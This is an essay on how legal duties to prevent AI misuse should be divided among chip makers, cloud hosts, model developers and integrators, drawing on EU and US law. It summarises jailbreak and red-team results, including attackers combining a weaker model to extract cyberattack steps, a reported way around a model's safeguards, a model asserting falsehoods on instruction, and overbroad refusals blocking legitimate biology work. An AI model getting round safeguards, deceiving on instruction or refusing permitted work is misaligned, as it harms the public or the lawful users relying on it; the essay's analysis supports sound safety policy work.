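A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and led the model to refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) notes that both problems limited how widely the company could use the classifiers. The newer, two-stage version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of real use. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that refusal rate would mean 5,000 mistaken refusals instead of 38,000. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the newer version and found one high-risk weakness.

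Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the contractor Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks. Fable alone never produced one. In four sessions, the contractor succeeded by also using a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable, in which case Fable added little to those attacks.

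Self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The comparison does not count misuse that both systems missed. The false-positive rate is tolerable because self-assessment is used only to set the order in which people review conversations. Since June 2026 it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is good evidence for self-assessment and a sign that the earlier monitoring could miss a lot.

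Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January 2026 edition of the page gave 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the August 2025 edition gave 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The eightfold rise in half a year could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection. The bans can also include people who used the service from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The totals do not show how many banned users opened another account.

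Users appealed against bans 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. Those reversals amount to 0.4 per cent of all bans, but the true share of mistakes could be higher because some wrongly banned users will not have appealed.

### When each request looks harmless

Suppose somebody asks a model on Monday for a polite letter in the style of a bank, on Tuesday for a translation, and on Wednesday for help sorting a list of names by age. Each request is ordinary, but together they may suggest a plan to defraud elderly people. A safeguard that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect that pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that potentially harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together.

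Requests can be connected only if somebody keeps them, but many business customers have contracts that require the developer to delete their data as soon as it has processed it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that would spare its customers such a requirement, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced its own alternative in September.

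Both alternatives let automated systems look for patterns across conversations without the developer's staff reading the conversations. Under Anthropic's, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Under OpenAI's, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to restrict the customer, who can appeal by sharing the content.

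Anthropic's arrangement, which alerts only the customer, suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key, but it would achieve nothing if the customer itself were the wrongdoer. OpenAI's arrangement gives the developer enough information to act on an alert, but not enough to check whether it was right. Under a graded duty, either arrangement could be acceptable for customers that the developer has vetted, provided that whoever receives an alert must act on it. The alert would also serve as a knowledge trigger, because a customer that had received one could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

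A developer's records cover only its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with websites and social media accounts. Another company may therefore notice the misuse first. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating one group of scammers after a lead from WhatsApp, then shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

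### Speed and the cost to lawful users

A classifier can block a request at once, and a developer can withdraw a model for everyone on the same day, but the developer may know too little about its users to stop only some of them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

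The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and access to Fable resumed on 1 July. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable had in the Amazon report. Lawful users therefore lost nearly three weeks of access, and some convenience afterwards, for what was probably a small gain in safety.

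Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. When Fable 5 launched, the margin for biology was so wide that the system blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. An August update reduced these switches by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

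A safeguard that affects few sessions overall can still severely restrict some users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. A novelist would probably never have noticed the safeguard, but a virologist could hardly use Fable for work. After the August update, Fable still blocked professional biology and drug development, and Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its access programme for life scientists. Vetting also tends to favour established institutions, whose staff can easily prove what they do, over independent researchers.

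Lawful users can object to a safeguard only if they know about it. Fable 5 originally had hidden restrictions on helping people develop advanced AI models. After researchers protested, Anthropic made the restrictions visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Wrongdoers can also infer from a visible block that something was detected, but that is a smaller problem than leaving many honest customers unsure whether they are getting the product they paid for.

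### Before and after an open-weight release

The developer of an open-weight model can monitor and ban only the people who use the model through the developer's own service. Its influence over everyone else's use comes almost entirely from what it does before release.

Developers can first act against misuse when they choose training data. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, recommends removing child sexual abuse material and keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual content so that the model does not learn to combine them. Filtering is less useful where the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes, since a model that has learned little about viruses is also a poor assistant for a doctor.

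Before releasing a model, the developer should test both the version it plans to publish and versions modified in ways wrongdoers might try. It can also release the model in stages, first offering it over a network, where the developer can still withdraw it, and publishing the parameters only if nothing alarming happens.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that by December 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months overall. In October the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A closed developer's safeguards may thus delay some attackers by about half a year, which gives defenders time to repair their systems. The safeguards probably don't delay scam messages at all, because much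 older open models write them well enough.

Partnership on AI records a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard of testing than closed ones, because few safeguards remain available after release. This fits the Court's test, under which a State must do most when its capacity to influence events is greatest. An open developer has the most influence before release, because it can do little to correct a misjudged danger afterwards, while a closed developer can still change its model.

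Opponents of a heavier duty at release can point out that open models protect privacy and let outsiders study how AI works. Expensive tests would burden universities and small firms most, and might still fail to predict how people would use the model. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another prevents very little misuse.

That last objection is strong for an ordinary model but weak for one well ahead of the rest. The duty at release could therefore depend on how much the model would add to what wrongdoers can already do. Anthropic proposes a similar comparison for judging jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anybody knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

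A regulator should compare a new model only with models already published, not with those that rivals are expected to publish. Otherwise two developers could each justify a release by pointing to the other's upcoming one, which is the kind of excuse the Court refused to accept from States.

Some people would instead lighten the duty after release, because a developer can't be expected to do what is no longer possible, such as recalling every copy. But a developer that had no duties after release would have no reason to find out how its model was being used. It can still read reports of misuse, warn the sites that distribute altered versions and use what it learns when deciding whether to publish the next model. Its licence can forbid harmful uses, though Partnership on AI concedes that such a licence may be hard to enforce. A heavy duty before release and a light one afterwards would match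 the developer's influence at each stage. Without the heavy duty before release, developers could lighten their obligations by giving up their influence over their models.

### Hosting sites and resellers

Most people get open-weight models from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The site knows which account uploaded a model, how the uploader describes it and how often people download it, but usually nothing about how they use it afterwards. It can recognise a model whose description advertises fake nude pictures of real people, and remove it within hours. It can do little about a general-purpose model that a few of its many users will misuse. Removing a model at least makes it harder for new users to find.

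Some hosting sites also run models on their own machines for visitors. Partnership on AI notes that these sites can monitor use much as an application's developer can. They should therefore have similar duties.

Resellers of access come between a developer and its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms, and Anthropic designed its new monitoring controls to work the same way there as for direct customers. A small reseller without such an arrangement is a greater risk, because the developer sees one busy account and an expelled fraudster can come back through the reseller under a new name. A developer could require resellers to check their customers' identities and attach a fixed ID number to each customer's requests. The developer could then link one person's requests and have that person cut off without learning their name.

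### What integrators know about their users

Integrators know what their product is for and often who is using it. A question about a fatal dose of a medicine means something different coming from a nurse logged in to a hospital's system than from a 14-year-old playing a game, but the developer may receive the same words in both cases.

An integrator can also see what the user does with the answer. If its product sends email, it knows whether a message went to one colleague or to 5,000 strangers. It may also receive complaints, if it gives people a way to submit them.

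An integrator can stop misuse more precisely than anyone else in the AI supply chain. It can suspend one user without disturbing the others. It also decides what the model may do, such as make payments, run programs or contact people outside the company, and it can require a person to approve the riskier actions. An integrator with a narrow product can block a great deal with almost no effect on lawful users. For example, a tax adviser's chatbot can refuse to discuss viruses without inconveniencing many of its users.

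Integrators can strengthen a model's own safeguards through the standing instructions they give it. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its newest model without such instructions, as an integrator first receives it, and again with the instructions from its own chatbot, Claude.ai.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without instructions | With Claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
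| Single harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Longer child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |

Without the instructions, the model failed on harmful requests about 11 times as often (5.33 per cent against 0.47 per cent). The graders were strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Anthropic ran both tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring, so neither column measures how much misuse gets through in practice. But the difference suggests that an integrator can prevent many failures with a page or two of text, though the model then refuses about one harmless request in 300.

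Anthropic wrote those instructions for a model it had built and tested. An ordinary integrator has to guess where the model is weak, and may never test its guesses. The integrator can also weaken the model's safeguards by accident, since instructions to stay in character or always please the customer may conflict with the model's training to refuse. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with instructions to assert falsehoods that seemed to do little harm.

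An integrator can suspend an account in seconds once it knows of a problem. But a five-person firm may not find out about a weekend problem until Monday, because nobody reads complaints at the weekend. It could set its software to pause suspicious accounts automatically, but a customer paused by mistake would then have to wait until Monday to regain access.

### What each side must tell the other

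*Regulating AI Agents* argues that AI agents widen the information gaps between developers and integrators, and that requiring providers to disclose what they know does not fix the fragmented responsibility that results.

The system card for Fable 5.1 shows why disclosure may not be enough. On page 66 of more than 200, Anthropic encourages companies that build on the model to add their own instructions, because adding instructions mostly eliminated the weaknesses it found in child-safety conversations. A small firm that makes a homework app could easily miss this advice, and nothing on that page requires the firm to follow it.

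A developer should instead give integrators a short list of the safeguards already running and the kinds of misuse they do not cover, along with tested instructions for common products. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for instance, do not cover ordinary fraud and scams, so an integrator whose users send messages to the public needs to know whether another safeguard does. The developer should also announce changes before they take effect, since an integrator may have built its own checks around the old model. It should share details that would help a wrongdoer only with customers it has vetted.

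In return, the integrator should tell the developer what the product does, whether children use it and what the model has permission to do. It should also attach a code number to each user's requests and report confirmed misuse. The developer can then look for the same pattern of misuse among its other customers, which no single integrator can do. This doesn't require the integrator to hand over every conversation.

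Developers use contracts to pass some of these duties to integrators and their users. A developer's usage policy binds the integrator, which has to impose similar terms on its own users because the developer often has no contract with them. Anthropic, for example, requires business customers that serve minors to apply additional safeguards. But a small integrator that accepts standard terms with a click may be promising work it cannot do. A promise to prevent all misuse protects the developer more than the public, because if something goes wrong, the developer can blame the integrator for breach of contract even though the developer had the better tools.

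A regulator should therefore not let companies use a contract to move a task away from the company best able to do it. The developer should remain responsible for refusal training, classifiers and detecting patterns that appear across many customers, and the integrator should remain responsible for permissions and dealing with individual users. Some safeguards have to be adjustable, for instance so that a hospital's staff can discuss overdoses. When a developer switches off a safeguard at an integrator's request, the contract should name the company that will watch for the misuse the safeguard used to catch.

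## How current law divides the duties

European law assigns most duties over AI by role, while American courts mostly look for fault. Neither system has a general rule that companies with more influence have a greater duty to prevent AI misuse, although some rules in both take account of what a company knows or controls.

### Roles in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. An integrator that sells a product under its own brand is normally a provider, and the business that buys the product is the deployer. A teenager who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate at home is neither, so other laws have to cover that conduct.

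The Act also places duties on importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the European representatives of foreign providers. Its full list of "operators" does not mention chip makers or cloud hosts (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law).

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of these systems must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as foreseeable use outside the system's intended purpose, so it covers a hurried recruiter ignoring the instructions as well as a criminal using the system deliberately for harm. These rules do little about most AI misuse, because fraudsters and blackmailers mostly use general chatbots and image tools, which seldom count as high-risk.

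The high-risk rules will also apply later than planned. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed the rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, it delayed the rules by a year, to 2 August 2028, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows.

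### When a downstream company becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties to a downstream company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chatbot. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff use an ordinary AI office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

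The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. However, the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use could exempt the company that knows the system best.

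Article 25 also requires companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance they will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) treats cloud hosts that offer access to models as such suppliers. It proposes that a provider should be able to ask for more information from suppliers whose input has more influence on the system's risks.

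That proposal comes close to a graded duty, but it covers sharing information, not preventing misuse. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Information from companies further upstream would have to pass through a chain of contracts, which Article 25 mostly does not address. This limit protects suppliers that do not know where their products end up, and it would exclude most chip makers. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or comments for the series in which the paper appeared.

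### General-purpose models

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators, explain its capabilities and limits to integrators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 53 does not require developers to prevent misuse of their models.

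Article 55 adds duties, but only for developers of models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the European Commission can add smaller models with similar capabilities or impact. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including with simulated attacks. These duties also apply to open-weight models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, according to its *General FAQ*. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

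The amount of training is a rough measure of influence. It is easy to check and tends to pick out the most capable models, but it does not reflect who uses a model or whether the developer can still stop them. The European Commission is reviewing the training threshold.

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives the details. Developers can show that they comply by signing it or by other means. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive measures against it. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Suggested safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, and releasing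 a model in stages. Everyday fraud is not one of the four risks, so a developer could follow the chapter closely and still do little about scam messages.

### The one-third test for modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ calculations.

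This test is badly suited to misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. Suppose somebody retrains an open-weight model to answer dangerous questions, using eight processors for ten hours. If each processor performs 400 trillion calculations a second, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. The threshold, a third of 10²⁵ calculations, is about 29,000 times higher. A modifier who looks only at the number would conclude that the original developer is still the provider. But the Commission describes the figure as indicative and promises to look at each case, so it could still decide that the modifier had changed the model's systemic risk.

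The guidelines consider control in one case, where a customer adjusts a model through the developer's interface. It may then be unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified the model, and the Commission says that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. But a site that only hosts an uploaded model is not its provider, even if it can remove the model within minutes.

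### A ban that depends on safeguards

The AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to prevent misuse in its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic, nonconsensual intimate images of identifiable people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

A company may not supply a system intended for this purpose. The ban also covers a general image tool if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result of using it without significant technical changes, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the pictures, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people observe or report. Free and open-source systems are not exempt.

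The company is therefore answerable for its precautions against misuse by its own users. This resembles an obligation of conduct, although the word "reliably" may bring it closer to an obligation of result. A regulator can also act before a victim comes forward if it can reproduce the pictures. But the ban applies to suppliers of AI systems, so a developer that sells only a model may fall outside it, even if retraining the model would work better than any filter an integrator could add.

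### Product liability after 9 December

The revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a right to compensation from the maker of a defective product for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. Software, including AI, counts as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after the sale. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component makes the whole product defective.

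Suppose a household robot runs on another company's AI model. A burglar talks the robot into unlocking the door and then injures the owner. If a court finds the model defective because such a simple trick defeated it, the owner can claim full compensation from either the robot maker or the model developer. Whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The burglar's crime does not reduce what the companies owe the owner.

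This joint liability avoids the problem in the 2007 genocide judgment, under which several States could fail together and none would have to pay. The owner doesn't need to work out each company's share and can leave that dispute to the companies. The owner still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, although the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and sometimes presume the defect or the link.

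Under the directive, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer that runs its model for customers therefore remains exposed to liability as long as it can update the model, whereas one that has released the parameters may be able to argue that it has lost control. A company could thus reduce its liability by giving up influence. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

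The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so many victims of AI misuse, such as a pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer, have no claim under it.

### Working chips and working servers

A chip maker could be liable for a chip that overheats and starts a fire, but not for a working chip that somebody uses to write ransomware, because that chip is not defective. Similarly, a cloud host's service may count as a component if a product cannot function without it, but a server that runs as promised has no defect.

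The AI Act has no role for chip makers or cloud hosts, so they have no general duty in European law to prevent AI misuse. They do have duties under laws with other aims, such as export controls on chips and the Digital Services Act's rules on illegal content. A cloud host that sells an AI product under its own name also has a provider's duties for that product.

### Strangers and special relationships in American law

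American common law generally does not require anyone to control a stranger's conduct to protect others, even when doing so would be easy. It distinguishes between creating a danger and failing to stop one. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship, either with the wrongdoer, such as a parent's with a young child, or with the victim, such as a hotel's with its guests.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A plaintiff could argue that a developer whose chatbot receives a similar confession should have the same duty. The developer could reply that it has no professional relationship with its users, and that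 most people who write about murder are joking, upset or writing fiction.

Courts have sometimes explained these exceptions by something close to the defendant's capacity to influence the outcome. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court wrote that such relationships put the defendant in the best position to protect against the risk. It nevertheless held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the chain from maker to shooter was long and the victims had not shown that the makers were "realistically in a position to prevent the wrongs". The same reasoning would probably protect a chip maker, but it would be less certain to protect a developer that had ignored repeated warnings about one customer.

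Under California law, influence over an outcome does not create a duty to protect others unless there is also a special relationship. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued both their sport's national body and the US Olympic Committee, which had power over that body. California's Supreme Court left in place a ruling that the national body owed them a duty and the Olympic Committee did not. The court held that policy considerations, such as how foreseeable the harm was, can limit a duty that a special relationship creates but cannot create one by themselves.

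Another exception, called negligent entrustment, applies to suppliers. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend can be liable for the crash, because the lender knew that particular driver was dangerous. Courts have mostly applied this rule to physical things such as cars and guns. Even if courts extended it to AI, the supplier would have to know, or have reason to know, that the individual customer was dangerous, not merely that some customers are.

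### Three Supreme Court cases

The U.S. Supreme Court has recently decided three cases on suppliers who knew that people were misusing what they sold, all in the suppliers' favor.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that imposes liability on anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The Islamic State had used the platforms for years to recruit members and raise money, and the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts. The family argued that the companies knew this and removed too little of the group's content.

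The Court rejected the claim unanimously. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and that the family had not alleged that the gunman used the platforms to plan the attack. The less someone helped with a crime, the more courts require them to have known about it before holding them liable. Here the companies had mostly failed to act, and their connection with the attack was remote. Thomas added that the family had identified no legal duty to remove customers who used the service for crime.

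In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun makers over weapons that traffickers supplied to drug cartels. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but not if they knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico therefore argued that the makers had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales. It said the makers knew certain dealers sold to traffickers and could have imposed stricter terms on those dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales.

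The Court again ruled unanimously for the suppliers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gun makers assisted. Most makers sold to distributors rather than dealers, and failing to police dealers was not assistance. Kagan contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case that kept selling one small-town doctor enormous amounts of morphine at a discount. A developer with one obviously criminal customer might resemble the pharmacy, while a chip maker that sells through resellers looks much more like the gun makers.

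The supplier in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the internet provider Cox, had better information. In about two years, music companies had sent it more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were copying songs illegally. Cox closed only 32 accounts for this. In 2019 a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox had contributed to the copying, because it kept serving subscribers who it knew would copy songs illegally again.

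The Supreme Court reversed that finding. Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, but not by showing only that the provider knew about it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but thought the majority had unnecessarily ruled out other forms of liability and left internet providers little reason to act against infringers.

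Cox knew which accounts were responsible and could close them, so a duty based on influence would have required a great deal of it. The issue in the three cases, however, was whether the supplier took part in someone else's wrong. The International Court of Justice made the same distinction when it found that Serbia was not complicit in genocide but had failed in its duty to prevent it. American law prohibits complicity but generally imposes no matching duty to prevent.

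These decisions leave legislators free to create that duty, because all three concern particular federal rules and none holds that a legislature cannot require suppliers to act on warnings. The copyright case would also do little to protect a company whose app exists to undress people in photographs, since a court that borrowed its test would probably find the app tailored to that abuse.

### California and New York

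California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have most of the duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model before release. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation.

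A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The law covers help with biological weapons, for instance, but not ordinary fraud. It also lets each developer choose the safeguards in its plan, much as opioid distributors could set their own limits for suspicious orders, and penalises developers that don't follow their plans. A cautious developer with an ambitious plan therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that promises little.

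New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar thresholds but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, so the law mainly requires disclosure.

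Neither statute gives duties to chip makers, cloud hosts or ordinary integrators. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required cloud hosts to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

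California filed its own suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The complaint follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has called that break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

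In these suits, the states accuse OpenAI of making a dangerous product and describing it dishonestly, so they don't have to argue that it had a duty to control strangers. Only some of their allegations involve misuse, such as a user asking ChatGPT for help with an assault. Receiving bad medical advice is not misuse, and neither was the Hugging Face break-in. Victories for the states could push developers to strengthen their safeguards without settling what a developer owes the victims of its users' crimes.

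### Roles or practical control

The software industry prefers duties assigned by role. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a trade association of business software companies, distinguishes developers, integrators and deployers (the businesses that use the finished product). It argues that each should have only duties it can carry out with the information it has. Otherwise, it says, companies would be responsible for things outside their control, and customers would be less safe because the duty would not fall on the company best placed to act. BSA points to privacy laws, which already separate companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on instruction.

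Companies would know their duties in advance, as they would under any rule based on role. The US government took a view similar to BSA's in March 2024. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) concluded that developers and deployers should share accountability because they have different knowledge and control.

BSA, however, justifies its roles by companies' information and control, which the roles don't always match. It says that developers generally lack information about how other companies use their tools. That is much less true of a developer that runs its model for customers than of one that has published the parameters. BSA also considers the deployer generally best placed to judge whether a use fits the intended purpose. But the deployer may be the criminal, and then someone further upstream has to notice the misuse. The paper has no role for chip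 makers or cloud hosts.

Reed and colleagues start from an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that it makes sense to hold a company accountable only if it has knowledge and the ability to control the risk at the same time. AI agents make this condition harder to meet, because they may choose their own tools and recruit other agents after every company in the chain has finished its work. Even so, Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI.

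A law could assign duties according to each company's role, then use its influence to decide how much it must do. The Act's rules for general-purpose models already do something like this, giving every developer basic duties and adding heavier ones for models above a threshold. The threshold could also depend on whether the developer runs the model itself, how many people use it, and how much more capable it is than models anyone can download. Companies would be somewhat less certain of their duties, though a regulator could partly fix this by publishing worked examples for each role.

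| Actor | Present duty | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | No general duty to prevent AI misuse. Must check buyers of some advanced chips | US export controls |
| Cloud host | No general duty to prevent AI misuse. Must let people report illegal content it stores and, from December 2027, agree to share information if it supplies a high-risk system | Digital Services Act; AI Act, Article 25 |
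| Developer of any general-purpose model | Document the model and inform integrators, with exemptions for open-source models. Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Developer of the most powerful models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In California, and in New York from January 2027, large developers must also publish a safety plan and follow it | AI Act, Article 55; the two state statutes |
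| Integrator | Keep adequate safeguards against sexual images made without consent. Pay for harm from defective products. Meet the high-risk rules from December 2027 where they apply | AI Act, Articles 5, 16 and 25; Product Liability Directive |
| Any supplier in the United States | Avoid taking part in customers' wrongdoing. Control a customer only where a special relationship or a statute requires it | Common law; *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* |

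## The graded duty applied to three cases of misuse

The six-part rule below sets out the graded duty so that it can be tested on real cases. It is a proposal, not existing law, and combines the Court's 2007 test with changes that companies, unlike States, seem to need.

### A rule in six parts

1. Every company whose product or service people use for misuse, or are likely to, has a minimum duty. It must keep basic records, give people a way to complain and answer complaints promptly.
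2. A company must do more once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk of a particular kind of misuse. It does not need to know who will commit the misuse or when.
3. The effort a company owes rises with its influence and with the gravity of the harm. Its influence includes whatever it could have kept or built at reasonable cost.
4. A company may use only lawful means. It need not take a step that would burden it or its lawful users out of proportion to the harm the step could prevent.
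5. A company cannot defend itself by arguing that the misuse would have succeeded anyway because others would have failed to stop it.
6. A company is in breach if it neglected reasonable steps that might have helped to prevent the misuse, even if nobody came to harm. A victim can claim compensation only for actual harm, in proportion to the chance that the missing steps would have prevented it. If several companies are in breach, the court considers their missing steps together.

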